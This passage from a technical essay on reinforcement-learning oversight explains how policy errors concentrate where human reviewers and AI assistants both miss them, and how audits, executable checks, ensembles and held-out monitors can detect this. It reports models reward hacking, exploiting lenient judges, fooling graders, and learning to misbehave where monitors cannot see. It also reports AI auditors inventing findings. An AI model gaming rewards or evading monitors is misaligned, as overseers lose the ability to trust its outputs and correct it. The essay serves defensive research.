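As training goes on, a review team usually accepts more of the policy's answers. The human and the assistant disagree less often, and the assistant flags fewer flaws. All of this should happen if the policy is improving, but also if its errors are concentrating in the joint blind spot. After two rounds of the retraining example, the team accepts 94.8% of answers, close to the 95% it would accept if every answer were correct.

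Training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm is designed to reduce, does not distinguish healthy runs from runs with reward hacking either. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for when to halt a training run, and the loss never rose in either kind of run. When a rule halted runs because their loss had leveled off, about 52% of those runs involved reward hacking. Halting every run at a fixed point did slightly better, at 57%, because that was the share of all runs that involved reward hacking.

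Only audited accuracy can tell improvement from concentration, which is why Zhou kept an answer key out of the reward.

### An audit across checkpoints

During training, the developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and later has each one answer the same prompts. Outside experts or executable tests then label a random sample of the answers that the team accepted. The developer also needs labels for a random sample of rejected answers, because the false-acceptance rate depends on both:

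F = a · f_A / [ a · f_A + (1 − a) · f_R ],

where a is the share of answers the team accepts, and f_A and f_R are the shares of accepted and rejected answers that are flawed. In the retraining example, the audit would give these results:

| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed share of accepted answers | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| Flawed share of rejected answers | 87% | 10% |
| False-acceptance rate | 22% | 92% |

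The first row alone looks like ordinary progress. The last row reveals that nearly all the remaining flaws now get past the team.

In a real training run, the team also changes as reviewers gain experience and the developer updates the assistant. To hold the team fixed, the same reviewers should use one frozen version of the assistant to judge flawed answers from early and late checkpoints. They should see the early and late answers in random order during the same period, without knowing which checkpoint produced each one.

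Wen and colleagues did most of this with reviewers who had no assistant. They drew 250 random questions from each dataset, hid which policy had written each answer, and never showed a reviewer the same question twice. The reviews took about 150 hours. They also asked reviewers how confident they were, and found that reviewers more often approved wrong answers with high confidence after the model was trained, which they could not have detected from yes-or-no verdicts alone.

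The false-acceptance rates covered only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so they don't reflect any change in which questions the policy fails. A full audit would report the rate with and without this restriction.

The experts should also record what kind of flaw they found, such as a wrong sum or an invented quotation, and whether the assistant flagged it. The developer can search a large sample of the starting policy's answers for the flaws that are common late in training, to tell selection from conversion. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The developer could treat each kind of flaw as a trait and use the framework to measure how much of its spread came from the team's verdicts.

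#### How many answers to label

Suppose the experts label n randomly chosen accepted answers and find no flaws. The 95% upper bound p on the true share of flawed answers solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

If a sample of 300 answers contains no flaws, the 95% upper bound on the true flaw rate is 0.99%. A higher rate would have produced at least one flaw in the sample more than 95% of the time. Zhou used a slightly more cautious formula for the judge that accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and got an upper bound of 1.0% on its false-acceptance rate.

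The bound assumes that the experts notice every flaw. If they notice four in five, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a flaw rate of 1.2%. The rate could be 5% if they notice only one in five, as the human did among the flaws the assistant missed in the earlier table of 100 flawed answers. The bound also applies only to the checkpoint and the kind of prompts in the sample.

Detecting a change between checkpoints takes more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false-acceptance rate from 40% to 55%, the team would have to judge about 170 flawed answers from each checkpoint. If 7% of answers are flawed, experts would have to label about 2,500 answers per checkpoint to find that many. Flawed answers become rarer as the policy improves, so the audit becomes more expensive, and developers may only be able to afford it on tasks with answer keys or good tests.

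#### Why disputed answers are the wrong place to look

Sending the experts only the answers that the team rejected or argued over would miss most of the flawed answers, because answers in the joint blind spot normally cause no argument. After two rounds in the retraining example, the team rejects only about 8% of the flawed answers. Most of those have blind-spot flaws that the team did not notice, and it rejected them for some other, mistaken reason.

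Afrin and Shihab showed that disagreement cannot reveal shared errors. They cite a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement among reward models to choose which examples people should label, and found that this worked no better than choosing at random. A developer can still label extra disputed answers to learn which reviewer is at fault, but should weight them correctly and never use them in place of the random sample of accepted answers.

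### Finding weak points before training

Developers can do some of this work before training the policy. Zhang scored how easily wrong programs could pass each task's original tests. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the reward that failing programs later received on those tasks.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that an AI judge's false-acceptance rate alone was a poor predictor of which of the judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit on mathematics problems. The rate gave the right prediction for two of nine starting checkpoints, the policy's own tendency to produce each pattern for four, and a measure called exposure for all nine. A small blind spot that the policy's answers reach constantly can affect training more than a larger one that they rarely reach, which may do little harm.

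Of three Qwen judges that Zhou tested, the one that was initially strictest accepted the largest share of wrong answers after training. An early audit can suggest where to look, but it can't replace later audits.

### Stopping early and staying close to the start

The simplest remedy is to optimize less, by ending training sooner or raising the KL penalty. *EvalStop* halts a run when its score on held-out evaluations gets worse. With an evaluation after every 5% of training, it saved 24% of the planned computation. Its decisions were at least 24 percentage points more precise than those of two simpler rules, even when the evaluations were noisy.

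Stopping training early works against growth, which takes time. It does much less against concentration, most of which can happen almost immediately, as in the first round of the retraining example. In Zhang's experiment, the rate of rewarded failures reached its long-run level within the first few training steps. Stopping early also leaves visible flaws that more training would have removed. In the retraining example, a developer who stopped after one round would be left with flaws in 8.9% of answers instead of 6.9%.

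The decision to stop retraining has to be based on an outside check. In the retraining example, the acceptance rate never falls, so a rule that stops the run only when that rate falls would never stop it.

### Combining several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) tested ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles often reduced overoptimization, particularly when their members already differed before they learned to predict rewards. But all the members shared some errors, and a policy could still exploit those.

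Later results are less encouraging. When Zhou trained a policy against three AI judges at once, it fooled a fourth even more than before. In the experiment with a Gemma policy, Zhou also tried counting an answer as accepted only if both a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge accepted it. The Qwen judge had played no part in training. Even so, in two runs where the policy had learned to exploit the Gemma judge, the share of wrong answers that both judges accepted rose from 32% to 54% in one and 61% in the other.

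A more basic limit of an ensemble of reward models trained on a human review team's verdicts is that it cannot correct for flaws the team overlooks. The models make different mistakes in predicting the verdicts, so combining their scores can cancel some of those mistakes and bring the reward closer to the team's judgment. But even if every model predicted the team perfectly, they would all accept the flaws the team misses. An ensemble also has to score each answer several times.

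### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

Collecting new verdicts on the model's latest answers keeps the reward model up to date, but catching the flaws that the reviewer and the assistant both miss requires a better reviewer or a better assistant.

Suppose the developer retrains the assistant after two rounds in the example, and it learns to flag half of the flaws in the blind spot. If the human again dismisses 10% of the warnings, one more round lowers the share of flawed answers from 6.9% to 3.8%. About 90% of the remaining flaws are still in the blind spot. Retraining the assistant can therefore reduce the harm substantially even though concentration hardly changes.

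To retrain the assistant, the developer needs examples of flaws that the team missed, which have to come from an audit. The reward for finding these flaws also needs careful design. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained AI auditors to investigate models that had been given hidden behaviors. With simple rewards, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better, but keeping false alarms rare also required training on models without hidden behaviors. When such models made up half of the training, a small auditor scored slightly higher than a much larger one on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0, and almost never raised a false alarm.

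Their auditors questioned other models rather than helping people review answers, and the hidden behaviors were planted. Still, DeepMind's critic had a similar problem, since it learned to object to nearly everything. A developer who retrains an assistant on missed flaws should probably include plenty of correct answers too.

### Executable checks

Some checks do not depend on how convincing an output looks, such as running a program's tests, verifying a proof with a proof checker, or comparing an answer with one the judge committed to beforehand. Where such checks exist, they are the strongest remedy, because they can catch flaws that both the human and the assistant would miss.

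A hundred tests leave fewer gaps than the two that Wen and colleagues used as a reward, but someone has to write or generate them, and errors can still gather in whatever they do not cover. The developer can measure this by keeping some of the tests out of the reward.

It also matters whether a checker errs by accepting too much or by rejecting too much. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy to reason about access rules, a task where the reasoning could be checked exactly. The policy exploited checkers that accepted too much, while checkers that rejected too much only weakened the training signal. The paper recommends the stricter kind if an error is unavoidable. Its main measurements used one small model, and its fitted constants did not carry over to other settings, but the result agrees with *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, where wrongly accepted programs did more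 damage than wrongly rejected ones.

Automated tests can't fully check many important outputs. A test can confirm that a program sorts a list, but it can't confirm that an essay is fair or that a safety argument rests on the right assumptions. For essays and safety arguments, tests can cover only some parts, such as calculations and quotations.

### Rotating reviewers

If the developer alternates between two teams of reviewers, the policy gets less reward for a flaw that only one team misses. Suppose the first team accepts 95% of answers with a certain flaw and the second accepts 5%. Each team reviews half the answers, so together they accept 50% of the flawed ones. If both teams accept 95% of correct answers, two rounds of selection reduce the ratio of flawed answers to correct ones by 72%, while the first team alone would leave the ratio unchanged.

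Rotating reviewers adds no work per verdict, but new reviewers need training, and their different standards make the reward noisier. Having both teams review every answer would remove the flaw faster but would double the labeling.

These measures don't help with a flaw that both teams miss. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from automatic tests, so the policy was not trained on any human reviewer's judgments. Most reviewers still made more errors when they evaluated its code after training. Different people with the same ten minutes and the same habit of writing simple tests probably would not have done much better. A second team therefore needs a different method, such as running harder tests or reading the code line by line, or an assistant that works differently.

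### Training on the audit's labels

Experts who audit accepted answers produce the examples of hidden flaws that the team could not supply. It would be wasteful never to train on these examples, because a few hundred could teach the reward model to penalize a whole class of mistakes, or teach the assistant what to look for.

If the developer trains the policy on the audited labels, the policy may learn to avoid the particular errors in that sample, so its score on the sample would no longer predict its performance elsewhere. The developer can guard against this by keeping some of the labels out of training. Afrin and Shihab follow the same principle in their method for certifying a group of judges, using one portion of the data to decide how to combine the judges and a separate portion to estimate the remaining error.

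Held-out labels from the same experts solve only part of the problem. Once the experts' judgments shape the reward, training favors flaws that they, like the other reviewers, miss, and they will miss the same flaws in the held-out sample. After enough training on expert labels, the developer needs a new standard, ideally one that works differently.

### Should the assistant supply the reward or the audit?

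A developer with an assistant that is good at finding flaws faces the same choice. The developer can let the assistant influence the verdicts that train the policy, or keep it out of training and use it to examine the results. The right-hand column below shows the retraining example with the human reviewing alone during training, so the flaws that only the assistant could flag survive, as do those in the joint blind spot.

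| After two rounds | Assistant helps set the reward | Assistant kept for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 6.9% | 17.7% |
| Share of flaws that only the assistant flags | 2% | 66% |

The first row shows the benefit of using the assistant in the reward. Training removes the flaws that the assistant can find, so the policy makes less than half as many errors. Without the assistant, the developer would be training a model to make mistakes that they already know how to catch. Real experiments also show a benefit, though a less dramatic one. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a critic raised peak accuracy and kept it from falling afterward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also supports using AI judges as rewards, provided that their rankings first pass an exact audit on held-out cases. The study trained against only one judge, which had passed the audit.

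The second row shows the case for keeping the assistant out of training. An assistant that never influenced training can still flag two thirds of the flaws, which alerts the developer that human reviewers are missing many of them. Once the assistant has helped set the reward, it finds almost no flaws, and the developer can infer little from that about how many remain. More generally, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) explains that penalizing what a monitor detects can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

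A developer that reserves the assistant for the audit can still filter out some of the flawed answers by having the full review team screen the policy's answers before anyone uses them. In the example, 8.0% of the answers that pass would be flawed, compared with 6.7% if the assistant had also helped with training. However, the team would have to review every answer and would reject 15% of them.

OpenAI's published guidelines use a model's outputs for reward and keep its step-by-step reasoning available for oversight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines recommend tuning automated graders to penalize models that exploit their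 test environments. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from those graders, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning.

It is hard to keep a model's reasoning hidden from its graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders could see the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Auditing checkpoints for errors that both human reviewers and their AI assistants miss would be a natural part of that evidence.

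If hidden tests or independent experts can find the same flaws as the assistant, the developer loses little by using it for the reward, and the policy makes fewer mistakes. If only the assistant can find them, using it for the reward removes the only way to tell how many remain. Hu and colleagues propose a compromise in which outputs flagged by a monitor update only a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even reward hacks that the monitors missed, though they tested only small models and simple monitors.

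A developer could also withhold the assistant from a random tenth of the training tasks and compare the flaws that appear on those tasks with the flaws on the rest. This would lose some of the assistant's benefit, and it would not fully isolate the two groups, because what a policy learns on one task carries over to others. But it would come close to the comparison that McAleese and colleagues wanted, and it would cost far less than training a second policy.
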